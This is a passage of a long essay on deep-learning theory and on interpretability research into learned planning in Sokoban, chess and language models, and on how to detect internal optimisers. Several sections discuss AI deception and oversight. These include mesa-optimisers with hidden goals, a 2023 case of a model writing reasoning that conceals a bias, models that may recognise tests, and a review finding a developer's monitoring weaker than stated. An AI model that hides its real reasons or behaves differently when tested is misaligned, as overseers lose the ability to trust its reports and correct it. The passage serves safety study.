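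Santurkar and colleagues also measured how much a layer's gradient changed when the layers before it took a step, in case a layer's average and spread were the wrong things to measure. Networks with batch normalisation often did worse on this measure too. A simplified network without non-linear operations had almost no shift of this kind. With batch normalisation, its gradients before and after the step were almost unrelated, but it still trained much better.

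Santurkar and colleagues proposed their own explanation, that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother. Each step of gradient descent relies on the slope measured at its starting point. On a smoother loss, that slope stays roughly right over a longer distance, so training can safely take larger steps. The researchers found that batch normalisation made the gradient far more predictable, in some measurements by a factor of nearly 100, and proved that it improves smoothness under certain conditions. Networks trained about as well with some other ways of rescaling the signals, which also smoothed the loss even though they made the inputs less stable.

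The experiment is strong evidence against the first explanation and somewhat weaker evidence for the second, since smoothness could accompany faster training without being its only cause. It also shows that people can invent a very useful method for what is probably the wrong reason. The same could happen to someone who designs an internal optimiser from a theory. Even if the optimiser succeeded, they would need experiments on the finished system to check whether it works for the reasons in the theory.

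### Adam and its broken proof

Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2014, is a version of gradient descent that adjusts the step for each weight. It keeps a running average m of the weight's recent gradients and a running average v of their squares, and moves the weight by the step size times m/√v. A weight whose gradients are usually small can therefore move at a useful speed. A setting called β₂ determines how long old gradients affect v. At each step, the new v is β₂ times the old v plus (1 − β₂) times the square of the latest gradient. A similar setting, β₁, does the same for m.

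Kingma and Ba published a proof that Adam converges on a class of simple problems. Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2018) found a mistake in it, which they described in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*. The proof assumed that a weight's effective step size never grows, but it can grow as the influence of large past gradients on v, the running average of squared gradients, fades.

They also constructed problems on which Adam fails. In one, a single weight must stay between −1 and 1. Its gradient could, for example, be 3 on every third step and −1 on the other two. The gradients add up to 1 over the three steps, so the weight should move down to −1. The table shows how far different methods would move the weight once their averages have settled, in multiples of the step size. Here β₁ = 0, so m is the latest gradient.

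| Method | Gradient 3 | Gradient −1 | Gradient −1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | −3 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Adam, β₂ = 0.1 | −1.05 | +0.76 | +0.97 | +0.68 |
| Adam, β₂ = 0.999 | −1.57 | +0.52 | +0.52 | −0.52 |
| AMSGrad, β₂ = 0.1 | −1.05 | +0.35 | +0.35 | −0.35 |

With β₂ = 0.1, Adam divides the large gradient by roughly its own size, so all three steps are similar in size and the two misleading ones outweigh the correct one. The weight ends up at 1, the worst possible value. AMSGrad, Reddi and colleagues' remedy, divides by the largest v so far, so the large gradient still affects later steps. AMSGrad's proof was also flawed. *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version* (2019) repaired it for some settings and proposed another variant for the rest.

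Engineers mostly kept using the original Adam, and reasonably so. Reddi and colleagues proved that for any fixed settings with β₁ < √β₂, which includes the usual ones, there is some problem on which Adam fails. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, point out that engineers work in the opposite order, choosing the problem first and then adjusting the settings. They proved that for each problem in a broad class, Adam converges if β₂ is above some threshold and β₁ is below √β₂. In the table, raising β₂ to 0.999 is enough to move the weight in the right direction.

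"Converges" here means that Adam reaches a point where the loss is flat, or gets close to one, which doesn't guarantee a good network. Engineers can still use the theorem, because the threshold is higher for smaller batches. If training goes badly with small batches, they should try raising β₂ first. Zhang and colleagues also tried 2,500 combinations of settings on each of two image datasets, and Adam did well at high β₂ for almost every β₁.

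Engineers could do without a valid proof for years because they can usually see when an optimiser fails. The loss stops falling or shoots up, and they change a setting and start again. They can't count on noticing that an internal optimiser has learned the wrong goal. Hubinger and colleagues' maze agent, which looks for red things instead of doors, has a perfect score throughout training. Adam's history is good evidence that useful methods can come before theory, but it gives little reason to think people can safely do without theory where failures are hard to see.

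### Why the classical bounds fail for large networks

A different set of theorems concerns how well a trained system will do on new data. A simple one applies to a learner that picks one rule from a list of M rules, fixed in advance, after seeing n random examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error on new data exceeds the error on the training data by at most

√((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Suppose the training set has 50,000 images and δ is 5%. If 20 bits are enough to specify any rule on the list, M is 2²⁰ and the difference is at most about 1.3 percentage points. A network with a million weights of 32 bits each is one of 2³²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible networks, and the same formula then gives a limit of about 1,490 percentage points, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

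More refined bounds measure how flexible a family of rules is instead of counting the rules in it. VC dimension, which Kosoy compared with her models of failure, is one such measure. But Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017) that flexibility alone can't explain why networks do well. When they gave the images in a training set random labels, standard networks still learned every label, but could only guess on new images. The same networks did well on new images after training with the correct labels, so any bound that depends only on the type of network has to allow for both outcomes.

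Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained a meaningful bound for a small network the same year, by accounting for how much its weights could change without spoiling its performance. So useful bounds are possible, but they require information about the particular trained network. This supports the analysts. Knowing the training method and the network's size is not enough even to predict its average error, and people who want to know about its goals will probably have to examine the network too.

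### Tuning large models with small ones

The most useful recent theory predicts how training changes with scale. Engineers have to choose a network's learning rate, the size of gradient descent's steps, along with many other settings. They would like to find the best settings on a small model and copy them to a large one, but with the usual methods the best learning rate depends on the network's width, the number of units in each layer. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) found that the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten when they widened a simple image classifier from 256 units to 8,192.

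A unit multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. One training step changes all these weights together, so the effects tend to add up instead of cancelling out. If each weight increases by 0.001 and every input is 1, the sum increases by 0.256 with 256 inputs and by 8.192 with 8,192. Maximal update parametrisation, or μP, compensates for this with different rules for different layers. For the middle layers of a network trained with Adam, it makes the learning rate inversely proportional to the width, so a rate of 0.01 at width 256 would become 0.000625 at width 4,096, which is 16 times wider.

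Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million weights and copied the settings to a 6.7-billion-weight version of the language model GPT-3. The tuning took 7% as much compute as training the large model once. The resulting model beat the published scores for GPT-3 of that size on most tests and was comparable to a version twice as large. For the language model BERT-large, each trial on a small model took about 1/220 as much compute as a full training run, so 256 trials took roughly as much as training BERT-large once. Copying the settings without μP made training break down.

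The comparison with GPT-3 was not entirely fair, because Yang and colleagues trained their model with more precise arithmetic than the original, and their own retrained baseline mistakenly handled word positions differently. They also could not explain why the best settings hardly change once a model reaches a moderate width, even though its performance keeps improving as it gets wider.

In *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) then found that the theory's assumptions hold only briefly. μP assumes that updates line up with a layer's inputs much better than the existing weights do, and that this advantage grows with width. When Kosson and colleagues trained language models, the advantage soon disappeared at every width. After that, it was mainly weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, that kept training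 consistent between wide and narrow models. The form of weight decay that works best with μP eventually cancels μP's correction. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) likewise reports research in which μP helped mainly early in training, unless engineers adjusted the weight decay.

On this account, μP mostly works by making the start of training gentler for large models, and Kosson and colleagues could largely replace it by raising the learning rate more gradually at the beginning. The theory still led engineers to a method that saved a great deal of computing, and several developers of large language models have used it. But μP is the second popular method, after batch normalisation, whose inventors seem to have been at least partly wrong about why it worked, in this case despite having a detailed mathematical theory.

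Muon, an optimiser from 2024, changes each layer's weights by a similar amount in every direction instead of following the strongest few. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the developers of DeepSeek-V4 adopted it. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that Muon needed 10–15% less text than AdamW, a common version of Adam, to reach the same loss. But in the smaller tests of *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), AdamW did better on language models when the two were compared by training time.

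### Deep learning theory in 2026

More than eight years after Rahimi's speech, Simon, Kunin and 12 colleagues (2026) wrote that training and using large models is still "more alchemy than science", even though their paper, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argues that a theory is on its way. They say that theory plays little part in everyday practice, and that nobody knows why Adam and Muon train large language models better than plain gradient descent does.

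Some researchers expect a theory of machine learning to resemble physics, and they call it learning mechanics. One of their examples starts from a textbook calculation. Suppose the loss near its lowest point is ½sw², where w is the weight being trained and s measures how sharply the loss curves. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηs. If η is 0.1 and s is 15, the factor is −0.5 and w shrinks towards zero. If s is 25, the factor is −1.5 and w swings back and forth by growing amounts. The boundary between the two cases is s = 2/η, which is 20 here.

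The textbook advice is to stay below the boundary. Experiments on real networks showed that the curvature often rises during training until it reaches about 2/η, then stays there without training breaking down. Theorists later explained this by showing that when the weights start to swing, the swings push the network towards a region where the loss curves less. Simon and colleagues report that the resulting equations closely match the path the weights take, at least when each step uses all the training data.

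Scaling laws are another example. They describe how the loss of a large network falls smoothly as developers add computing power, data or weights. If the loss is proportional to computing power raised to the power −0.05, for instance, ten times as much computing power reduces it by about 11%. Developers use such laws to plan their largest training runs, but they measure the exponent on smaller runs because nobody can reliably calculate it in advance for realistic data.

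In both examples the theory followed the experiments, as LeCun would have expected. To the objection that decades of work have produced no general theory, Simon and colleagues reply that large networks are recent and that researchers can measure everything about them, including every weight and gradient. Most sciences can't measure what they study so completely. Simon and colleagues also think people will need a theory they can read themselves if they are to oversee AI systems.

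Learning mechanics has a drawback for the study of internal optimisers because it deals mainly in averages. Simon and colleagues prefer accurate predictions of typical behaviour to guarantees about the worst case, and they place the study of a model's goals at the opposite end of the science from their own work. Li and Teng showed that a model can have an excellent average and still fail completely in a rare environment. A theory might predict a network's loss to three decimal places without revealing what the network was searching for.

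### Learning rules found by machine

People may not need to invent learning methods, with or without a theory. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, published in *Nature*, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) had a computer search for a learning rule. In Q-learning, Watkins's formula specifies how to change an estimate after each experience. Oh and colleagues replaced most of that formula with a neural network, which took in what an agent had done, predicted and received, and produced targets for the agent to learn towards.

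They trained many agents on many games with this rule, and used gradient descent to adjust the rule so that its agents earned more reward. The resulting rule did better on the Atari games than every existing human-designed rule. It also beat several leading rules on sets of games that were not used in the search.

Human ideas about reinforcement learning shaped the search. The researchers gave each agent a standard estimate of how good its actions were, along with extra predictions whose meaning they left open. When they examined the finished rule, they found that some of the extra predictions changed shortly before important events, such as large rewards. The rule also used later predictions to correct earlier ones, as Q-learning does. People could recognise this because Watkins and others had already described the idea.

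This is a small example of the situation that worries Hubinger and colleagues, since one optimiser produced another learning procedure that nobody had written. It is an easier case than theirs because Oh and colleagues knew where the rule was and what it was for, while an internal optimiser could be anywhere in a large network. But the example suggests that a theory can be useful even when it didn't produce the method, because people can use it to decide what to look for.

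### From learning to agency

AdaBoost, Adam and μP are ways of fitting data and, like most of these theories, are not about what a rational agent should believe or choose. Their record shows that mathematics can help people train networks, which few on either side of the debate deny. It gives much less evidence about whether decision theory or theories of logical uncertainty are useful.

Q-learning is the exception. It rests on a definition of ideal behaviour as maximising expected future reward, so it applies expected utility theory to an agent that stands outside its environment, like Demski and Garrabrant's Alexei. It is the best precedent here for theory-first design, because people described the ideal, proved that a simple method reaches it, and then built a practical version. The theory of agency gave the deep Q-network's designers a goal for training, but it did not make the trained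 network easy to understand. They knew only what they had trained it to estimate, and could not look at its weights and see why it valued one position on the screen above another.

Expected utility theory has influenced safety research in a different way. In the Future of Life Institute's 2020 podcast, Shah said researchers used it everywhere and that no other model of agents came close. Many had argued that advanced AI would maximise expected utility and therefore try to gain power. Shah objected that the theory alone doesn't predict this, since any behaviour maximises some utility function. He had believed the argument for half a year, and Shlegeris said he had also been wrong to find it persuasive. Both still thought the early worries about AI were broadly reasonable. They had mistakenly expected a theorem about consistent choices to predict particular behaviour, and anyone who applied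 the theory to a trained network could make the same mistake.

Famous cases are also a poor guide to how often theory succeeds. riceissa noted that people at MIRI sometimes named Turing, Shannon and Maxwell as precedents, and LeCun named the telescope and the steam engine. Both lists contain only successes. Suppose researchers develop 200 theories and 2,000 practical tricks, and 1% of each turn out to be important. People will remember 2 theories and 20 tricks, and tricks will seem ten times as likely to work, even though the success rates are the same.

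A fairer test would start with a list of topics written before the results were known, such as MIRI's 2014 agenda. One of its four topics, logical uncertainty, led to logical induction, which advanced the theory but is far too slow to use. One agenda is a very small sample, and far fewer people worked on it than on deep learning.

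## What has analysis found inside networks that plan?

Hubinger and colleagues described internal optimisers in 2019 but did not claim to have found one. Researchers have since looked for them using interpretability, which means explaining a trained network's behaviour by examining its internal computations. They have made the most progress with a small network that plays a puzzle game.

### Thinking time in Sokoban

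In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a warehouse onto marked targets. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The levels researchers use have four boxes and an 8 × 8 playing area.

In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind introduced DRC, a type of network that learned to play Sokoban well by trial and error, without being given a search procedure or a model of the game's rules. In the usual set-up, the network gains 10 points for solving a level and 1 for each box it puts on a target, and it loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. DRC is recurrent, meaning that it keeps its internal state from one step to the next and can continue a calculation it has already begun. It has three layers and runs through them three times before each move.

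Guez and colleagues found that showing the network the opening position ten times before it moved improved its solve rate by 4.7%. We would expect this if the network was searching, since a fixed set of rules of thumb would benefit less from extra time. But the extra passes might have helped for another reason, such as giving information time to spread from one side of the board to the other, and researchers had to look inside the network to find out.

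### Reading out a plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did this with their own DRC network. They counted an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. They guessed that a network planning in Sokoban would store two facts about every square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either could also be "never".

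They searched for these facts with linear probes. A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to predict some fact from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs. A linear probe scores each possible answer by multiplying every activation by a weight and adding up the results. The DRC network has 32 activations per square in each layer, so a probe with five possible answers needs 32 × 5 = 160 weights. A probe that small, given the activations for one square at a time, can't work out a route across the board by itself.

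Most squares are "never" squares, so accuracy is a poor measure. If 90% of squares were "never" squares, a probe that always answered "never" would be 90% accurate. Bush and colleagues used a score that counts all five answers equally, which would give that probe only about 0.19 out of 1. Their actual probes scored far higher than probes trained on the picture of the board.

When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' answers on the board as arrows, the arrows usually formed routes from boxes to targets. The network built several routes at a time, some forwards from a box and others backwards from a target. In some levels it first laid out an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. The researchers also made the player stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 games. During those steps, the decoded plan predicted the player's later moves more and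 more accurately, as it would if the network were using the extra time to search.

### Why a probe is not enough

Suppose a network stores the direction of its next push in two places, A and B, but computes its move only from A. A probe can read the direction from B perfectly, yet setting B to zero won't change any moves. So a successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Researchers can test whether the network uses it with a causal intervention, which means changing the activations and observing what the network does.

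Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long path, and 200 more in which a box could. Without intervention, the network took the short path. They then added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations along the short path, and its weights for the direction of the long path to the activations at the start of that path. The intervention counted as a success only if the network solved the level by the long path. As a control, they repeated the experiment with random numbers of similar size in place of the probe's weights.

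| Layer changed | Player's path, probe weights | Player's path, random | Box's path, probe weights | Box's path, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random numbers worked surprisingly often in some cases, and their success varied widely between sets, so the first-layer result for boxes is not very impressive. The third-layer results are hard to explain unless the network acts on the stored routes. Bush and colleagues also examined the network at 50 points early in training and found that it began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once the probes could read its plans well.

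### How the network builds a route

Bush and colleagues had found a plan, but they based their account of how the network made it mostly on watching the arrows change. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced the method to the weights of another DRC network, which had trained for 2 billion steps.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that they could interpret the network's activations without a probe. The activations form 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square. Many channels stand for a direction. If the "box right" channel is high on some square, the network will push a box right from there. They classified 59 of the 96 channels as path channels. Erasing what the path channels had stored from the previous step cut the network's solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still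 cut it by 41.3%, so the difference wasn't due only to the number of channels.

They also tried to make the player take a different action by changing the channels directly. This worked 86.3% of the time with the channels for box movements and 53.2% with those for player movements. With probes, the figures were 82.5% and 20.7%. Some of the probes' weight was on channels that only correlated with the plan, like B in the example above.

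The network builds a route using small grids of weights called kernels, applied identically at every square. Some kernels raise the path channels next to boxes and targets. Others copy a high value to the neighbouring square in the same direction, extending the route forwards from the box or backwards from the target. A weaker set copies the value into a channel for a different direction, so a route turns only when something stops it from going straight.

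Walls produce negative values. The kernels that extend a good route also carry these values back along a bad one, erasing the route square by square until an earlier turning becomes more attractive, which programmers call backtracking. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues found moments when a route was collapsing next to a negative value, and made that value positive. The route then survived in 85% of cases in the channels that hold distant moves, but in only 49% in the channels that hold the next few moves, where negative values also have other uses. When two directions compete for the same square, each lowers the other's value, and the one that started slightly stronger soon dominates.

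This account at least partly passes Woodward's test for an explanation, because it predicts what will happen under new conditions. The network trained on 10 × 10 grids, including the outer wall, and fails on some simple zigzag levels larger than 15 × 15. Taufeeque and colleagues saw that the values in the path channels faded as a route got longer. Multiplying the weights that maintain those values by 1.2 let the network solve zigzag levels up to 25 × 25. Much larger increases made the plans chaotic. They also found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four more separately trained networks, so the method isn't unique to one training run.

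Twenty-one of the network's channels have no clear meaning. The player sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and returns to the first to save steps, but nobody knows what determines when it switches. Moving the player by one square, or slightly changing an obstacle, can change the chosen route for no apparent reason.

### What the Sokoban network wants

Taufeeque and colleagues say their network shows that internal optimisers that act in an environment exist. Earlier work had found transformers that fit a line to examples in their input, which is a form of optimisation but barely counts as agency.

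Their best evidence about the goal concerns the penalty of 0.1 per step. An agent that had learned this part of the reward would choose short routes because they incur a smaller total penalty, but the path channels do not record a route's length. The network usually takes the short route because it finds that one first. If a route grows by one square from each end on every pass, a 6-square route joins up after three passes and a 10-square route after five, by which time the network has already settled on the shorter one.

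The researchers confirmed this by giving the network two half-finished plans, for routes of 13 and 7 squares. When both needed two more squares, the network chose the long route, even though it took more steps. When the long route needed three more squares and the short route two, it chose the short one. A tester who only watched ordinary games would have concluded that the network aimed to save steps. This is a harmless version of Hubinger and colleagues' maze, where an agent that seeks red things looks like one that seeks doors.

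Whether the network meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition is less clear. It builds and discards candidate routes, so it does search. But the definition also requires an objective that the system represents explicitly and uses to score the candidates. The targets have their own channels, and routes grow out of them, but no part of the network scores finished plans and compares them. The preference for short routes exists only in how the search runs. It seems fair to call this an internal optimiser with a partly implicit goal, a kind that the 2019 definition did not cover well.

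### Look-ahead in a chess network

The Sokoban network is small, and researchers chose it because it already seemed to plan. Leela Chess Zero is a much larger system that volunteers built to win at chess. The full program combines a hand-written tree search with a network that suggests moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies only the network, with the search switched off. The network has about 109 million weights, processes each position once, and still plays at a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

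Most chess positions don't need much calculation, so Jenner and colleagues selected about 22,500 of 900,000 puzzles, keeping those that this network solved but a weaker version did not. In one of them, White gives up a knight, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then moves a rook for checkmate. The knight move makes no sense to a player who hasn't seen the rook move. The researchers therefore asked whether information about the rook move, the third move, affected the network's choice of the first.

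The researchers used a causal intervention called activation patching. They ran the network on the original puzzle and on a slightly altered position, such as one with an extra piece, that made the right move weaker. Then they ran the original puzzle again, replacing the activations for a single square with those from the altered position. If the network then gave the right move a lower probability, that square's activations must have held information the network used to choose that move. The method suits Leela because its network has separate activations for each of the 64 squares.

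In the middle of the network, the square where the third move would land was unusually important. Patching it in one layer reduced the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most important of the 61 squares not involved in the first move, the third move or the alteration would lower it only to about 37%.

Jenner and colleagues also found a component that carries this information from the third move's square to the first move's. It is an attention head, a part of a transformer that controls how much each position draws on every other. They set one of its entries to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this cut the probability of the right move from 50% to 18% or lower. A probe also predicted the third move with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on an untrained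 copy of the network, so the probe wasn't working out the move by itself.

Together, these results are good evidence that the network looks ahead in hard positions. They don't show that it searches, because Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares it with others. They also could not say exactly how the look-ahead works.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) tested whether the network considers alternative lines. He collected 609 puzzles with two equally good first moves, between which the network had little preference. Disturbing the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line, as expected if it were comparing them. He also found traces of the fifth move and weak traces of the seventh. But the network used different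 attention heads for different patterns of captures and checkmates, and Cruz could not rule out that it was matching sophisticated patterns instead of planning. His probes could also read the opponent's replies, but patching gave no clear evidence that the network used them.

### Puzzles that the network solves and then gets wrong

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025; revised 2026) is the most informative later test of the Leela result. It suggests that people could not predict the network's moves even if they completely understood its look-ahead.

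Researchers took the activations after each of a chess network's 15 layers and fed them straight to its output stage, to see which move it would have chosen if it had stopped there. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer preferred the winning move but the last layer switched to a losing or weaker one. There were about 37 such puzzles for every 100 hard puzzles that the network solved, and nearly half of the 37 ended in checkmate.

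Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner's experiments on the forgotten puzzles to test whether the look-ahead had failed and an earlier layer had simply been lucky. They found that the network had computed the winning line without playing it. The third move's square was still unusually important, the same attention head still passed its information back, and a probe could still identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

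The late layers seem to favour safe moves. In the forgotten puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues studied most closely, 87% of the solutions involved giving up material, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. To test this explanation, they used steering, which means adding a fixed set of numbers to a layer's activations to strengthen or weaken some tendency in the network. Steering the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

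The training target does not appear to explain the forgotten solutions. The network was trained to copy the choices of Leela's full search, not to solve puzzles, but on the forgotten puzzles that search put 93% of its weight on the winning move. The network's second output, which estimates who will win, also rated the position after the winning move above the position after the network's chosen move in 97% of the puzzles. Caution probably helps the network in ordinary games, since the last layer that drops these solutions also raises its overall rating by about 600 points in the researchers' own tournament.

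Steering shows that a preference for safety can cause the error, but not how the network implements that preference. The researchers measured safety with formulas from the chess program Stockfish, and the network may use different concepts. But there is good evidence for their more general conclusion that look-ahead does not always determine the move, so someone who found it and assumed that it did would make confident mistakes. Anyone who finds a search inside an advanced AI system will also have to find out what else influences its actions, and when those influences override the search. A system that performs badly on a test may also have worked out the right answer internally, which matters for safety.

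### Rhymes chosen in advance

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A model writing a couplet might improvise until the last word and then look for a rhyme, or it might choose the rhyme first and write towards it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic investigated which of these the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku does.

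The researchers could not read the plan from single activations, because each activation in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things. They trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate some of the model's layers using a much larger set of features. Only a few of these features are active at once, and people can often say what each one stands for. By tracing which features affected which others, the researchers could draw a diagram of how the model arrived at a particular word.

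In their best-known example, the first line ends with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The model then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, it wrote a different line ending in "habit". The intervention matters more than the diagram because it changed words in the middle of the line as well as the last one, so the model had been using the rhyme to choose the words leading up to it.

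Such a diagram describes the imitation, which may differ from the original model, and it covers a single prompt. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that an account of a network's weights applies to every input, whereas the explanations from Lindsey and colleagues are valid only for the prompts they examined. Training the second network also takes a great deal of computing power.

*What's the plan?* (2026) uses a method that takes far fewer resources and applies it to many models. The researchers steered the activations towards a rhyme such as "-ight" and checked whether the model wrote a line to match. In question answering, they could similarly steer a model towards an answer such as "whale". The results held across models, and the parts of the networks that carried the plan resembled those in Haiku. However, most open models with up to 30 billion weights stored the coming rhyme at the last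 word of the first line, while Haiku seems to have moved it to the line break.

*What's the Plan?* shows that a finding about one model holds fairly generally. These models plan in an everyday sense, because they represent a word in advance and write towards it, but nobody has shown that they generate several possible lines and choose the one that scores best. They may instead have learned separate habits for what usually comes before each rhyme.

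The same paper mentions a more worrying example from 2023, in which Miles Turpin and colleagues biased a model towards a wrong answer. The model often wrote out a chain of reasoning that led to that answer, without mentioning the bias. It must have been using the answer before it wrote the argument. This can mislead people who rely on a model's written reasoning to find out what it is planning.

### Search, evaluation and objective

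An internal optimiser needs a way to generate candidates, a way to evaluate them and a criterion for the evaluation. Researchers have recovered some of these components much more fully than others.

| Network | Search | Evaluation | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (DRC) | Most of it, down to the weights | Partly: stronger routes suppress weaker ones | Partly: routes lead to targets, but path length doesn't count |
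| Chess (Leela) | Look-ahead along one or two lines, method unknown | Some signs that it weighs two lines | Not found |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Candidate rhymes | Unknown | Not found |

The last column matters most for safety, and it is the emptiest. Sokoban made it unusually easy to fill in because the goal is a coloured square on the board, so researchers could look for a channel that was active at that square. A goal such as keeping a user happy or passing a test has no location. Even with Leela, whose training rewarded only chess, researchers can say that the network looks ahead to checkmates, but not what it is trying to achieve when its late layers favour a quiet move.

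The researchers all relied on prior knowledge of planning, though to different degrees. Bush and colleagues chose their two facts about each square before training any probes, and a probe can only find what researchers have thought to test for. Jenner and colleagues chose chess partly because people know how to write chess programs, and so "know what reasoning to look for". Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels by eye, which needs fewer assumptions, but they recognised the parts by comparing them with textbook search algorithms. Those algorithms have a representation of the situation, a model of what each action does, a rule for what to explore next and a value for choosing a plan.

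These analysts did rely on theory, but only the basic kind known to any programmer who has written a route-finder. They did not need expected utility theory or a theorem about what agents must contain. Their findings also went beyond what they had assumed. The two facts about squares did not imply that the network would search from both ends at once, which is unusual among the planning methods that people build into game-playing agents. Lindsey and colleagues had expected to show that their model did not plan its rhymes, but found that it did.

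People may find the part of a network that resembles an algorithm they know and overlook the rest. The 37 channels outside the Sokoban network's plan accounted for a tenth of its success. In Leela, the part that resembled an algorithm was working properly in exactly the positions where the network went wrong. An advanced system might plan in a way that no textbook describes, and then researchers wouldn't know what to look for, whether they used probes or examined the network by hand.

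### The most capable models

Nobody can yet read the goals of a leading AI model from its weights, so developers have to rely on less direct evidence. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend) that affects their behaviour in general. It bases this on its experience with earlier models, experiments on deliberately adversarial training processes, a review of how it trained the current models, and an assessment of how they turned out. It acknowledges, among other limitations, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that some misalignment that appears only in certain contexts may be harder to find than it expects.

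METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published its assessment of this argument in October 2026 as the *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The best guess of Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), like Anthropic's, was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. But they thought the report fell far short of what people would need to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Material omitted from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders had reason to believe.

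Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

They agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and their judgement had little to do with knowing what the models were aiming at. Limited capability will be a weaker reason for reassurance with each more capable model, while a reliable way of finding a model's objective would not depend on the model being weak.

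## Can an optimiser found by analysis be rebuilt on purpose?

If developers can't yet read a trained network's objectives, they could try writing some of them in beforehand. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues, mostly at Google and ETH Zürich, have done something close to this. They found that small trained transformers fit a model to the examples in their input. After working out the method, the researchers designed a layer that does the same job better.

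### A step of gradient descent inside an attention layer

A language model given the prompt "1 gives 2, 2 gives 4, 3 gives" may well answer 6, although its weights don't change. This is in-context learning, and it could be a form of optimisation. Suppose the rule to learn is y = w × x, the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors. At w = 0, the slope of the loss is −(2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = −10. One step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 moves w to 1, so the prediction at x = 3 is 3.

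An attention layer can reach the same answer without storing w. For each position in the input, the layer computes three lists of numbers, called a key, a value and a query. To update a position, it multiplies that position's query by every key, then adds up the values, weighted by the results. Ordinary transformers first turn these results into positive weights that add up to 1, an operation called softmax, which linear attention leaves out.

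Let each example's key be its input and its value be its output, and let the query be the new input, 3. With the same factor of 0.1, linear attention gives

0.1 × (2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3) = 0.1 × (6 + 24) = 3

Gradient descent adds up the products of inputs and outputs and then multiplies by 3, while attention multiplies by 3 before adding, which gives the same result.

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) gives weights that make a linear attention layer do this for any number of inputs and any starting w. The layer also subtracts the new w's prediction from each example's output, which leaves 1 and 2 here. A second layer can then take another step, which raises the prediction to 4.5, and a third raises it to 5.25. Exact least squares, which finds the w with the smallest possible loss, gives w = 10 / 5 = 2 and a prediction of 6, so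 each extra layer halves the remaining gap.

### What training finds

*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) points out that the existence of such weights doesn't show that training will find them. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained a single linear attention layer on regression problems, each with ten examples of ten input numbers. Every problem had a new random rule, so the layer could not memorise the answers. The trained layer did exactly as well as one step of gradient descent with the best step size. After rescaling, its weights looked like the ones the researchers had derived by hand, and a layer using the average of the two sets of weights did equally well.

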